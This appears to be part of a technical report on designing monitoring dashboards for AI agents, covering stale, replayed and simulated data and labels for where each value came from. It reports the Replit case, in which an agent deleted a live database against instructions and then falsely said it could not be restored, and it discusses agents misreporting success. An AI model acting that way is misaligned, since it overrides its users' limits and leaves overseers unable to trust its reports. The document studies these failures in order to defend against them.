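OpenTelemetry is a shared standard for how programs produce and send measurements, logs and traces. It is now commonly used to monitor AI agents. Designers can use it to detect missing data, but it doesn't determine what the absence means.

In OpenTelemetry's *Metrics Data Model*, each measurement carries the time of observation and can carry the start time of the unbroken sequence it belongs to. Software that receives the data can use these two times to find gaps that no measurement covers. The document calls the stream "implicitly undefined" in such a gap and marks this part of the standard as still in development. The standard also includes a flag for "no recorded value", equivalent to Prometheus's stale mark, whose specification is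 stable. A component has to be running to set the flag, so it can't be the only sign of a failure.

Each company writes its own alert rules, which determine whether a gap is treated as a crash and how long it must last before anyone is alerted. Gosmar and colleagues cite this as one reason for a separate protocol, in which every compliant server derives "unreachable" and "stalled" in the same way. A company that keeps OpenTelemetry can get the same benefit by setting an expected interval for each agent and an alert for each missed deadline.

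Running totals hide gaps in the data. Suppose agent 7's count of messages sent is 100 at 14:00 and 160 at 14:10, with no data between. A graph that joins the two points with a line shows a steady six messages a minute, but agent 7 may have sent all 60 in one minute. A supervisor would want to know about that burst if the agent had unexpectedly switched from drafting messages to sending them. The total is correct, but the dashboard should show the ten minutes as missing instead of drawing a line across them.

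### Values that arrive but never change

Message deadlines do not help if messages keep arriving with the same old content. European grid operators had this problem in January 2019, when a frozen reading went uncorrected for 44 hours. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), published by the operators' association, ENTSO-E, traces how it happened.

At 13:25 on 9 January, a telecommunication line between two substations on the border of Austria and Germany failed. It had carried measurements to the German operator TenneT of the power flowing through four cross-border power lines. The equipment sent a new value only when the old one had changed, so a failed connection looked the same as a steady power flow. TenneT's automatic controller, which adjusts power plants to keep exchanges on schedule, kept using the last reading, an export of 723 megawatts.

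Germany's wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts at the time. As the wind dropped over the next day, their output fell to 4 gigawatts and the flow across the four lines reversed, with up to 330 megawatts coming in from Austria. The controller still counted 723 megawatts going out, so it calculated a false surplus and cut generation. This caused a shortage of up to about 1,000 megawatts, while TenneT's figures showed a balanced system.

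The controller had two inputs for each line, one as a backup, but TenneT's equipment produced both by copying the same measurement. When staff checked the inputs at 17:00 on 10 January, the two values agreed and staff found nothing wrong. At 23:00 they phoned the neighbouring operators and compared readings for every border line. These agreed too, because TenneT's staff were reading correct measurements taken elsewhere. Staff did not compare those measurements with the controller's inputs until the next morning, when they found the error and corrected it by 09:37.

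The problem also showed in the grid's frequency, which did not depend on TenneT's data. A shortage of power slows the generators and lowers the frequency, which averaged about 0.03 hertz below its normal 50 across continental Europe. The coordinating operators noticed this only at 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after the freeze, because the deviation was small and grew slowly. At 21:02 that evening, it coincided with a larger dip that regularly occurs when power trading schedules change on the hour. The frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the largest deviation since 2006, and the French operator's equipment automatically cut off 1.7 gigawatts of industrial demand. The frozen reading contributed to this fall by leaving less margin for the hourly dip, but did not cause it alone.

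ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes the checks that operators adopted afterwards. A flat-line alarm goes off if a reading changes by less than a set amount within, for example, one minute. The operators also agreed to take the main and backup readings from different sources over different communication paths, and to compare measurements with estimates from a model of the network. An independent alarm is based on the grid frequency's effect on electric clocks, which run slow when the frequency is low. It goes off when the clocks gain or lose six seconds within four hours. A steady deviation of 0.03 hertz would trigger it after about two hours and 47 minutes.

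Flat-line alarms suit power flows because a real flow always fluctuates a little, but an agent's status can correctly read "working" for an hour. The designer therefore needs to check a value that should change, such as a progress counter during a task or an average response time. If agent 8 reports an average of exactly 820 milliseconds in thirty consecutive heartbeats, something is probably repeating an old number. The alarm should wait longer than the longest natural standstill in past data, and the check should pause when the agent has no work, so that idle nights don't set it off.

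Sending data only when it changes saves traffic, and it is safe if a regular message also confirms that the connection works. In ASP, agents report each change when it happens and send heartbeats in between.

### When the browser loses its connection

All these checks run on a server, and a browser that has lost its connection cannot show their results.

ASP sends updates to the browser through Server-Sent Events, a web standard in which the browser opens a connection and the server keeps writing messages into it. If the connection closes, the browser tries again after a short delay. WHATWG (2024), which maintains the standard, describes the default delay as probably a few seconds. The standard also requires the browser to tell the server the number of the last event it received when it reconnects. ASP makes these numbers compulsory so that the server can send whatever the browser missed.

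This repairs a connection that the browser detects it has lost. But a connection can also fail without either end closing it, for instance when a device between them drops it. The browser only receives data on this connection, so it may treat the connection as open long after the last message. The draft protocol requires neither regular messages on the stream nor any reaction from the dashboard when the stream goes quiet. If a server forwarded every heartbeat, twelve agents would produce a message about every 0.8 seconds and a silence would be easy to detect, but the dashboard would still need code to check for it.

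The comment lines that servers commonly send to keep quiet connections open do not help a web page detect silence. Equipment between server and browser often closes connections that carry no data. tianpan.co's blog post *The SSE Keep-Alive Your Reverse Proxy Stripped* (2026) lists default limits of 60 seconds for Amazon's load balancer and the web server Nginx, and 100 seconds for Cloudflare's cheaper plans. To stay within such limits, servers usually send a short comment line every 15 to 30 seconds. However, as the tutorial *Heartbeat and clean up* points out, the browser ignores comment lines, so the page's own code never sees them and cannot tell when they stop.

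The server should send an ordinary event, perhaps every 10 seconds, containing its current time and the number of the latest update. The page keeps its own timer and marks every row as out of date if no event has arrived for 25 seconds. The timer should compare clock times instead of counting ticks, because browsers slow down pages in the background. After the page reconnects, the mark should stay until the page has processed all updates up to the latest number, since the missed updates describe past states.

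### Send a test event through the whole path

Each check so far covers one part of the path, and any of them can fail. If the program that enforces heartbeat deadlines stalls, no agent is marked unreachable and the page looks healthier than before. The restart at FirstEnergy showed that confirming a program is running is not enough to establish that it works.

An end-to-end check closes this gap by regularly sending a known event from the source and confirming that it appears on the screen. The version here is inferred from the failures above and is not an established standard. The company adds a thirteenth agent that does no work. Every 20 seconds it reports the next number in a sequence, and the report passes through the same kind of adapter and the same queue, store, query and stream as the other agents' reports. A number is better than a word such as "OK", because an old "OK" looks the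 same as a new one.

The page has the time at which the test agent sent each number, so it can calculate the number's age. If the path normally takes up to five seconds, the newest number should never be more than 25 seconds old, or 45 if one report goes missing. A warning at 50 seconds would allow for one lost report and still leave 20 seconds before the 70-second limit. It would also reveal a queue that had fallen behind, which a check that heartbeats are still arriving would miss.

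The test agent should sometimes fail on purpose. For example, it could stay silent for a minute every hour. The server should then mark it unreachable after 25 seconds, and if the server doesn't, the deadline check itself has stopped. Alerts take a different path, so they need their own test, such as a regular test message to a mailbox that a small program reads. The program contacts the supervisor only if a message fails to arrive.

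A frozen browser cannot trigger an alarm. The page can therefore send each number it receives back to a program on separate equipment, which phones the supervisor when the numbers stop arriving. The returned numbers show that the page's code is running, but only someone looking at the screen can confirm that the number is visible.

The test agent checks only the steps it shares with the other agents. Agent 3's own adapter can repeat an old status while the test number rises normally, so each working agent still needs its heartbeat deadline and progress counter. The order and error totals must also exclude the test reports, and the test agent should have no access to the payment system.

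## Keep recordings, simulations and self-reports apart from observed data

A test agent sends invented reports through a live system, which is safe only if nobody mistakes them for real ones. Checks for silence, age and frozen values would not catch such a mistake, because a false value can arrive on time and change as expected. They would also miss other substituted data, such as a command shown as a result or an agent's own account of its work. The designer therefore has to record where each value came from.

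### Simulated missiles on a live warning display

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, falsely showed a mass missile attack on North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, attributes the warning to simulated data that had inadvertently entered NORAD's live computers.

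*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. According to Brown, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, which is unsurprising because a test scenario must resemble an attack to be useful. They therefore followed the procedure for a mass raid.

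The officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensors. US senators Hart and Goldwater explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the warning system used two kinds of sensor that relied on different physical effects. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars tracked the missile itself. On 9 November both were working normally and neither showed an attack. Some sensors also sent their data straight to other command posts, bypassing NORAD's computers. Officers at those posts noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, Brown wrote, and officers at NORAD began to notice them after about a minute. They formally judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

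The warning still set off a military response. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

The accounts differ on important details. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Carter's national security adviser was told first of 250 missiles, then of 2,200, and then, in a third call, that other warning systems showed no launches. According to the headline of another National Security Archive publication, the number was 1,400, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That conflicts with Brown's account, and Brown had an interest in reassuring the president. But he and Gates agree that other warning sources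 contradicted the alarm.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because a simulated attack used to test the computers had reached the live display in some unexplained way. After a four-month investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

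Because NORAD had not found the fault, it could not repair it and had to keep test data away from the live system altogether. It first banned connecting the test computer without warning everyone concerned. It then spent $16 million on a separate test facility away from its headquarters, with equipment that worked like the live system. The facility was more reliable than the ban because it removed most of the opportunity for error instead of relying on people to follow a rule. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, since testing no longer took place on the live system.

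### Test messages that look like real ones

In June 1980, NORAD had two more false alarms, this time from messages that checked its communication lines. NORAD constantly sent these messages to other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On 3 June, a display at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

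According to Hart and Goldwater, officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues depended on the fault being random. Only the comparison with the sensors had also worked in 1979, when the simulated attack followed a realistic pattern and the same information appeared at several command posts at once.

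NORAD gave the line-check messages a different format with no missile count, so a corrupted one could no longer look like an attack. It also added a display that let its own staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events had continued, although its summary does not attribute them to test data.

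False data can also distract people from a real emergency. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began while they were looking for the source of the error.

At the wholesale company, a new version of agent 5 should therefore run in a separate copy of the system, with its own database and passwords and no connection to the bank. The test agent has to be an exception because it checks the live path. Its reports should use their own format, containing only a sequence number and a time, and the order and payment tables should reject that format so that even a damaged test report can't turn into a payment.

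### Recordings played to the control room

Attackers can show operators old data, as one version of Stuxnet did. Stuxnet was malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) worked out from the code what the plant's operators would have seen.

The earlier version recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and repeated them in a loop while it interfered with the equipment. The control room's screens would have shown normal operation, and any software alarms would have received the same false readings. A check on the age of the data would have passed, since new messages kept arriving.

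Many accounts say that the later, better-known version also replayed recordings, but Langner disagrees. This version suspended the normal control program, which then stopped updating the centrifuge speeds in the controller's memory. A screen that read this memory would have shown the last speeds from before the attack, which would have looked right because a centrifuge normally spins at a constant speed. In this report's terms, the earlier version showed replayed data and the later one stale data. A flat-line alarm on the speeds would not have helped, but a progress counter in the normal control program would have stopped.

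This evidence shows what the software could do and includes no testimony from operators. Langner did not know how many controllers were infected or whether the plant displayed centrifuge speeds in this way. He thought staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the speed changes if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound, unlike the readings on the screen, did not pass through the controller.

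Software can detect a short looped recording by checking for exact repetition, because real sensor readings fluctuate slightly at random. If the last digit of each reading is effectively random, the chance that 21 readings in a row have the same last digits as the 21 before them is one in 10²¹. But this check misses a long recording played only once, and it is useless for values that are normally constant.

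### Sequence numbers and fresh challenges

A more general defence is to make each message impossible to reuse. Agent 5 can number its reports 801, 802, 803 and so on, and attach to each a code calculated from the report, its number and a secret key. If an attacker sends report 801 again after 803, the server rejects it because it has already received that number. The attacker cannot relabel it as 804 because the code would no longer match. The server has to keep the last number through a restart, or it may accept old reports.

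Sequence numbers show whether messages arrived in order, but not how old they are. Reports 804 to 900 would pass a sequence check even if an attacker or an overloaded queue held them back for an hour and then released them in order.

A fresh challenge also detects delay. The server sends a long random number that it has never used before, so no earlier recording can contain it. The source must take a new reading and return it with the random number and a code that covers both. If the server sends the challenge at 14:00:00 and receives a valid answer at 14:00:03, the reading is at most three seconds old. Both times come from the server's clock, so the source's clock does not have to agree with it.

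The limit holds only if the source takes the reading after it receives the challenge. An adapter that has the key could return a valid answer with an agent's status from an hour ago, so the component that makes the observation should hold the key. Neither method helps if an attacker controls that component. Stuxnet ran inside the controller, so its false readings could have carried correct numbers and valid codes.

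### A random signal in the controls

Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, compare a replay attack to intruders recording security video and playing it back during a break-in. Their defence is a challenge that works through the physical process, in which the controller adds small random changes to its commands. These changes affect the real equipment, so their effects appear in new measurements, whereas a recording contains only the effects of earlier changes. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes the detector as checking whether the system responds to these changes as its model predicts.

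Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, give the calculation for systems with many sensors. With one sensor it is simpler. At step k, the controller sends the command

uₖ = uₖ* + Δuₖ

where uₖ* is the best command for controlling the system and Δuₖ is a secret random number with mean zero and variance q. A model of the system uses the commands to predict the next measurement. The residual is the difference between the actual measurement yₖ and the prediction ŷₖ:

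rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

In normal operation, the residual has mean zero and a known variance σ². The detector squares the last N residuals, adds them up and divides by that variance:

g = (sum of the last N values of rₖ²) ÷ σ²

It raises an alarm when g passes a threshold chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. The average value of g is

- in normal operation: N
- during a long replay: N × (1 + 2s ÷ σ²)

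Here s is the variance that the random signal adds to the model's predictions, and it is proportional to q. The factor of 2 arises because the prediction contains the effect of the new random signal while the recording contains the effect of an old one.

Without the random signal, s is zero and the two averages are equal. Yaghooti and colleagues show that the detector is then useless if the difference between the model's estimates and those behind the recording shrinks to zero over time. If that difference grows instead, the detector eventually catches a long replay.

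Suppose s is half of σ², so that a replay doubles the average of g. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detector that uses 10 readings has a threshold of about 23 and catches a replay in about 31 per cent of checks. With 50 readings, the threshold is about 76 and the detector catches a replay in about 89 per cent of checks. Better detection takes longer, however. If readings arrive once a second, the 50-reading detector needs 50 seconds of replayed data. The calculation assumes that successive residuals are independent, which is not quite true during a replay.

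The random signal also makes control worse, because the controller no longer sends the best command. Engineers often measure control performance by a cost J, which rises as the system strays from its target and as the controller works harder to correct it. The random signal raises this to

J′ = J + c × q

where c depends on the system. Doubling q doubles both the extra cost and s. In the example in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the researchers chose a signal that raised the cost by 40 per cent of its optimum, which many plants could hardly accept. The trade-off remains a research subject in *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026), which treats the size of the random signal as something to optimise against the chance of detection.

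More frequent measurements do not necessarily improve detection. Yaghooti and colleagues found that when readings are very close together, sensor noise swamps the effect of the signal and a detector that uses a fixed number of readings stops working. When readings are too far apart, both control and detection get worse. The researchers illustrated their method on a simulated drone.

Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2016) found a more serious limit in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*: the method catches attackers who only record and replay data but fails against those who also infer how the system behaves. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise*, a 2015 conference paper, proposes a method that avoids the cost in control performance by looking for signs of replay in the signals'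 frequencies. It assumes that the signals travel over a channel with a particular kind of random noise.

AI agents have no comparable mathematical model, but the company can use the same idea. It could occasionally give agent 8 an invoice with a randomly chosen total and check that this total appears in the agent's result. A stuck agent, or an adapter that repeats an old status, could not supply the right total. A 20-second test every ten minutes would use about 3 per cent of the agent's time. Because the invoice is simulated data on a live system, it needs a label that stays with it, and the payment system must not pay it.

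### A light that showed the command

A control room can also show false data because its designers made a display show the command sent to a device rather than the device's actual state. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical signal to hold the valve open stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before they closed a second valve in the same line, and a large part of the reactor core melted.

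The light worked correctly and was up to date, but it showed whether the valve had been sent a command to close, and the operators needed to know whether it had closed. Other instruments offered clues, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. But the operators knew that a valve had been leaking into that pipe before the accident, so the temperature did not seem unusual. The light was only one cause of the accident, since the operators also misinterpreted other readings related to the amount of water in the system. US regulators later required plants to give control rooms a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed.

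An agent dashboard makes the same mistake if the supervisor presses "stop" and agent 7's row immediately changes to "stopped". At that moment, the dashboard has only sent a command. The row should read "stop sent" until something other than the command confirms that the agent has stopped. If agent 7 has been sending a message to customers every four seconds, the mail server's log is a good check. Twenty seconds without a message, when five were due, suggests that the agent has stopped. If messages continue, the supervisor can block the agent's access to the mail server.

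The command is still worth keeping. If a row shows both "stop sent at 14:02:00" and "last message at 14:02:16", the supervisor can tell that the stop has not worked as intended, which neither fact would show alone. The dashboard should therefore store the command and the observation in separate fields, so that one can't overwrite the other.

### Simulations that reappear in the history

Even if a dashboard clearly labels simulated data, the label can be missing when somebody looks at the data later. A recent example is AutoLab, an experimental site for wireless networks with mobile robots. In *AutoLab*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a public web page called LIVE that shows where the robots are, which access points they are connected to and what traffic is passing between them.

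When no physical experiment is running or about to start, the page can show a scripted scenario for visitors to explore. The scenario produces the same kind of data as a real experiment, so the page marks it as "virtual mode". During an experiment, visitors can check the map against video from the robots' cameras.

A second page, HISTORY, lets visitors step through the past 24 hours. It records whatever LIVE received, including virtual scenarios, and deliberately does not separate these from physical experiments. Chen and colleagues explain that it is meant to reconstruct the state the site showed at the time, however that state arose. They rely on physical logs, screenshots or demonstrations for claims about what the robots did.

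That is a reasonable choice for a public demonstration whose operators keep separate experiment records, but it would be a poor one for a dashboard that investigators may need after an accident. They would have to establish what happened and what the supervisor saw from a record that lasts only 24 hours. Without origin labels, they could not tell whether a robot that moved in the record also moved in reality. They would also have an incomplete account of what the supervisor saw if the dashboard showed a "virtual mode" label that the record leaves out.

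Unlabelled simulations can also distort statistics. Suppose the company's agents process 3,000 real orders in a month with 10 errors, and a training exercise adds 300 simulated orders with 12 errors. The true error rate is 0.33 per cent, but a report based on the combined history would show 0.67 per cent. A manager might restrict agents that are working well. In another month, an unusually easy exercise could lower the combined rate and hide a real increase in errors.

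The company should therefore store each record's origin with it and include that origin in exports, charts and summaries. It should also keep the records for as long as somebody might need to investigate. If agent 5's mistakes are usually discovered when suppliers complain 30 days later, a 24-hour history will be too short to investigate most of them.

### An agent's account of its own work

When agent 5 reports "invoice paid" on the dashboard, the report is evidence that the agent produced those words, but the payment may still have failed. The agent might have taken the bank's response, "accepted for processing", to mean "paid", or written its summary without checking the result. A sensor can also be wrong, but its reading results from the thing it measures, while an AI model can write a fluent report of success whether or not it succeeded.

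In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming platform. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database despite his instructions to make no changes, and had then told him that he could not restore it. He later found that he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

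Most of the details come from one customer's posts, so the case can't show how often agents give false accounts. But the false statement about restoring the data could have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it. He corrected it by trying the restore function, not by questioning the agent further. Like NORAD, Replit responded by keeping work in progress away from the live system.

The company can measure how often its agents falsely report success. Suppose it compares 300 of agent 5's "paid" reports with the bank's records and finds no errors. The error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the agent makes 200 payments a day, that would be up to about two false reports a day. Since software can match payments with bank records, it makes sense to check all of them.

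Some tasks leave no such record. If agent 2 reports that it has resolved customers' complaints, a person may have to read a sample of the conversations or ask the customers. Another AI agent can help choose which conversations to read, but its judgment is an estimate, and it may share agent 2's weaknesses if both use the same model or read the same summary. The checking agent should work from the original messages and tool results, not from agent 2's account of them.

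When an agent's report disagrees with an outside record, the dashboard should keep both, as the Agent Status Protocol requires for outside reports about an agent's health. "Agent 5: paid. Bank: no payment" is more useful than either half alone because it shows the supervisor that the payment is missing and that the agent is reporting it as made.

### Give every value an origin

Every value should therefore carry a label that records how it was produced. Six labels are enough for the twelve-agent dashboard.

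| Origin | Example | What the supervisor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The bank's record shows agent 5's payment | The payment took place |
| Estimated | A forecast says agent 9's van will leave at noon | The van will probably leave at noon, if the forecast's assumptions hold |
| Commanded | The dashboard sent "stop" to agent 7 | Somebody gave the order |
| Simulated | Agent 8 processed a test invoice | Agent 8 can process invoices, but no real invoice changed |
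| Recorded | Agent 3 was "working" at 14:00 yesterday | Agent 3 had that status then |
| Self-reported | Agent 5 says it has paid an invoice | The agent made that claim |

The component that creates a value should attach the label, because it may be impossible to tell afterwards where the value came from. Later steps should pass the label on unchanged. If a value arrives without a label, the dashboard should mark its origin as "unknown" and never treat it as observed data.

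"Recorded" needs its own field because data can be both recorded and simulated, as in a replay of yesterday's training exercise. Replacing the "simulated" label with "recorded" would repeat the weakness of AutoLab's history page. The record should also keep the original observation time so that replayed data does not look new.

A value calculated from several others should be labelled with all their origins. If the bank has confirmed 11 payments and only agent 5 reports the twelfth, "12 payments made" is partly a self-report. "11 confirmed, 1 reported by the agent" takes little more space and shows the supervisor which payment to check.

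Labels mainly prevent honest mistakes. An attacker who can change a value can probably change its label too, unless the authentication code covers both. A label also has no effect if the program receiving the data ignores it, as the Royal Majesty's autopilot ignored the flag on the ship's estimated positions.

The company should therefore make its software enforce rules based on the labels. The program that closes invoices could accept only an observed payment from the bank, and the payment system could reject anything marked as simulated or of unknown origin. The supervisor could still use agent 5's own report to decide which invoice to look at next, since a mistake there would waste only a minute of her time.

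## Show age, quality and mode on the screen

Detecting a stale or missing value helps only if the supervisor finds out. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver detected that it had lost its signal, but it displayed the warning as two groups of small letters that nobody read.

NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes an upset at a chemical plant during which the control computer became so overloaded that it stopped updating the control room's screens. The operators got no warning, so they did not know the readings were old. They adjusted valves, waited for the screens to respond, and kept adjusting until the valves were fully open or fully closed. This made the upset worse, and the unit eventually went into an emergency shutdown. A line reading "No new data since 14:02" would have given the operators a reason to stop.

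### What the design guidance asks for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the design of control rooms against NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), better known as NUREG-0700. The guidelines are not legal requirements, and reviewers may accept a design that departs from them. The edition of 2020 added a section on degraded displays and instruments, which asks for:

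- a feature that shows that the display and the instruments behind it are working
- an alert when delays slow the updating of the screen
- "distinct display changes" when a failed sensor or component makes the information invalid
- a quality label on data, such as valid, invalid, unvalidated or estimated
- a way for operators to request a check of the system without disturbing the plant.

NRC suggests the date and time as an example of the feature in the first item. On a web page, a clock shows only that the browser is working, so it is better to show the age of the newest test event.

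NRC supports its guidelines with an experiment at Halden, a Norwegian research centre. Two crews of nuclear operators each handled five simulated accidents, four of them with missing or incorrect readings. The crews usually discovered the bad readings, typically after somebody pointed out a suspicious one and the whole crew checked it against other instruments. They missed some when they were busy with another part of the accident or with the details of a procedure. Instrument failures also led them to use the wrong procedures. The operators trusted the displays less after incorrect readings than after missing ones. With only two crews, the researchers could not test any of this statistically.

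*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (Hill, Polzin and colleagues, 2023), written for the Fermilab particle accelerator near Chicago, has a similar rule that came from the people who use the screens. The guide drew on interviews with 15 operators, and feedback on a proposed overview page included a request to show whether its data was live or stagnant. The guide therefore requires that "displays should indicate when data presented is live or no longer up-to-date". It also requires a visible heartbeat from the control system, and it reserves green for live values and magenta for historical ones. An agent dashboard that already used green for "healthy" could not safely copy these colours, because a live "degraded" status would confusingly appear in green. Hill and colleagues advise giving each colour only one meaning.

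The US military's design standard, MIL-STD-1472, has long required designers to make a display's failure immediately apparent to its user. It also prohibits using the absence of a signal to mean that equipment is ready or within tolerance. FirstEnergy's operators relied on such an absence when they took a lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

The FAA's circular on cockpit displays, AC 25-11B (2014), treats a hidden failure as worse than a visible one. It defines misleading information as incorrect information that the crew does not detect because it looks correct and credible. If a monitor detects the error and alerts the crew, the information no longer counts as misleading. The circular rates a wrong attitude reading (the aircraft's pitch and bank) on both pilots' main displays as potentially catastrophic, and the loss of those displays as less severe if a standby instrument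 still works. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a failure one grade lower less than about once in ten million. Manufacturers may therefore let the main displays go blank at least a hundred times as often as they may let them mislead both pilots.

### Quality flags that stay with the value

A dashboard can show that a value is unreliable only if that information arrives with it. OPC UA, a standard that industrial equipment from different manufacturers uses to exchange data, has a widely used format for this. A value can carry a status code, the time at the source and the time at the server. The code starts with one of three grades:

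- **Good:** the value is fit for normal use.
- **Uncertain:** the value may be usable, but something is wrong. One detailed code in this grade means that updates have stopped and the value is the last usable one.
- **Bad:** the value is not usable, for example because the sensor has failed or no value has ever arrived.

The detailed codes matter because the supervisor's next step depends on why a value is uncertain. If agent 8's response time is uncertain because the link has failed, she should check the link, but if somebody typed it in by hand, she should ask that person.

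NRC also separates invalid data, which has failed a check, from unvalidated data, which nobody has been able to check. Trained operators may still find unvalidated data useful, so under the guidelines it stays on the screen with a clear label. When the bank's system is down, "Agent 5: paid, not yet checked with the bank" is a fair description, while "failed" or "confirmed" would be wrong.

Flags can make data look better than it is. OPC UA messages save space by leaving out the status code when a value is good, so if an adapter discards the codes, every value looks good. A flag can also become outdated. A value that was good at 14:02 still has its "good" flag in the database at 14:30, so the server has to compare the value's age with the age limit each time it prepares the page.

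Averages can hide a bad value. Suppose three agents have response times of 800, 820 and 0 milliseconds, where the zero comes from an agent that has stopped measuring. The average is 540 milliseconds, which looks like an improvement. NRC advises identifying failed instruments before averaging so they do not distort the result. Here the dashboard should show "810 ms, from 2 of 3 agents". Operators should also be able to open the individual readings behind a combined value when a check fails.

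### Remove the value, mark it or estimate it

Once a value passes its age limit, the dashboard can remove it, keep it but mark it as stale, or replace it with an estimate. The best choice depends on what the supervisor might do with the old value.

A dashboard should remove an old value when it could prompt a harmful action and has little other use. When an airliner's attitude data fails, the artificial horizon disappears from the screen and a warning flag replaces it. On the agent dashboard, a countdown reading "40 seconds left to cancel" becomes dangerous when the page loses contact with the bank, because the supervisor may finish something else before cancelling. The page should replace the countdown with "Cannot confirm whether the bank still holds this payment" and keep the cancel button, since trying to cancel does no harm. It should not leave an unexplained empty space, because she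 could read that as zero or as "no payment".

Most old status information is worth keeping on the screen if it is marked as old. Agent 3's last known task, for example, helps the supervisor find out why the agent stopped and which invoice needs attention. The wording should make clear that the status is in the past, as in "Last report 14:02, 8 min ago: working on invoice 4417". The page should calculate the age itself, because most pilots in the weather-display experiment did not consistently work it out from a timestamp. It should also show whether the value has passed its age limit.

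von Kelsch and colleagues proposed subtler cues for mission planners, such as cards that look worn as their information ages, along with changes to a card's border, background or position. These could help someone look over many cards quickly. But fading the text, a common choice on web pages, can make a row look unimportant just when it needs attention. An added label or symbol avoids this problem.

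An estimate is useful when the supervisor needs a current figure and a model can supply one within known limits. Remote robot operators sometimes use predictive displays, which show the expected effect of a command immediately, before the real picture arrives. NRC cites research in which these displays reduced the problems that delay causes. They work because engineers can model the movement of a robot arm well.

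The display should show the estimate's uncertainty as it grows. The Royal Majesty's officers saw their estimated position as a single point for 33 hours. If the display had drawn a circle around that point, with a radius that grew by one nautical mile an hour, the radius would have been 33 nautical miles when the ship grounded 17 miles from the displayed position. A circle that large would have warned the officers not to rely on the estimate to steer through shipping lanes.

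Estimates about agents are riskier because they often assume that the agent is still working. Suppose 60 invoices are waiting for agent 6 at 14:00. Two more arrive each minute, and the agent normally clears three. If the agent then stops reporting, there are two possible answers at 14:10:

- if agent 6 is still working: 60 + 20 − 30 = 50 invoices
- if it stopped at 14:00: 60 + 20 = 80 invoices

A model based on its normal speed would show 50, which is wrong in the very case the supervisor needs to know about. Showing "between 50 and 80" is less precise but correct.

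An estimate can also make a faulty reading look more believable. In an experiment reviewed by NRC, Reising and Sanderson asked 44 students to diagnose faults in a simulated pasteurising plant. Some displays used a sensor for every value, while others calculated some values from the remaining sensors. In the researchers' example of a water tank, the display calculates the inflow from the water level, so a level sensor that drifts upwards also makes the inflow appear to rise. The two readings agree, and the tank appears to be filling. A separate inflow sensor would give a conflicting reading and reveal the fault. Only the group with both a full set of sensors and a graphic display of how the values related got at least half of its diagnoses right.

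NRC acknowledges that results from students using a simple simulation are a limited guide to professional control rooms. But the mechanism does not depend on who is watching, and the Royal Majesty's position alarm failed for the same reason.

Other experiments suggest that people can use uncertainty well when the display keeps it up to date. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator through icing conditions with an automated aid that advised them how to respond. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence in its own advice had fewer stalls than those who knew only how reliable it was overall. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide when to leave for a bus. With the best display, which showed the possible arrival times as a set of dots, participants earned about 97 per cent of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than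 with no uncertainty shown. These experiments support showing a range with an estimate, but neither tested data that had stopped arriving, so they don't show that people will cope with a stale estimate.

| Treatment | When it is right | Example on the page | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The old value could prompt a harmful action | "Cannot confirm whether the bank still holds this payment" | She reads a blank as zero |
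| Keep, marked with its age | The old value helps her find or repair the fault | "Last report 14:02, 8 min ago: working on invoice 4417" | She overlooks the mark |
| Estimate | A model gives useful limits and she needs a current figure | "Between 50 and 80 invoices waiting" | The model assumes that the agent still works |

### Count the twelve agents

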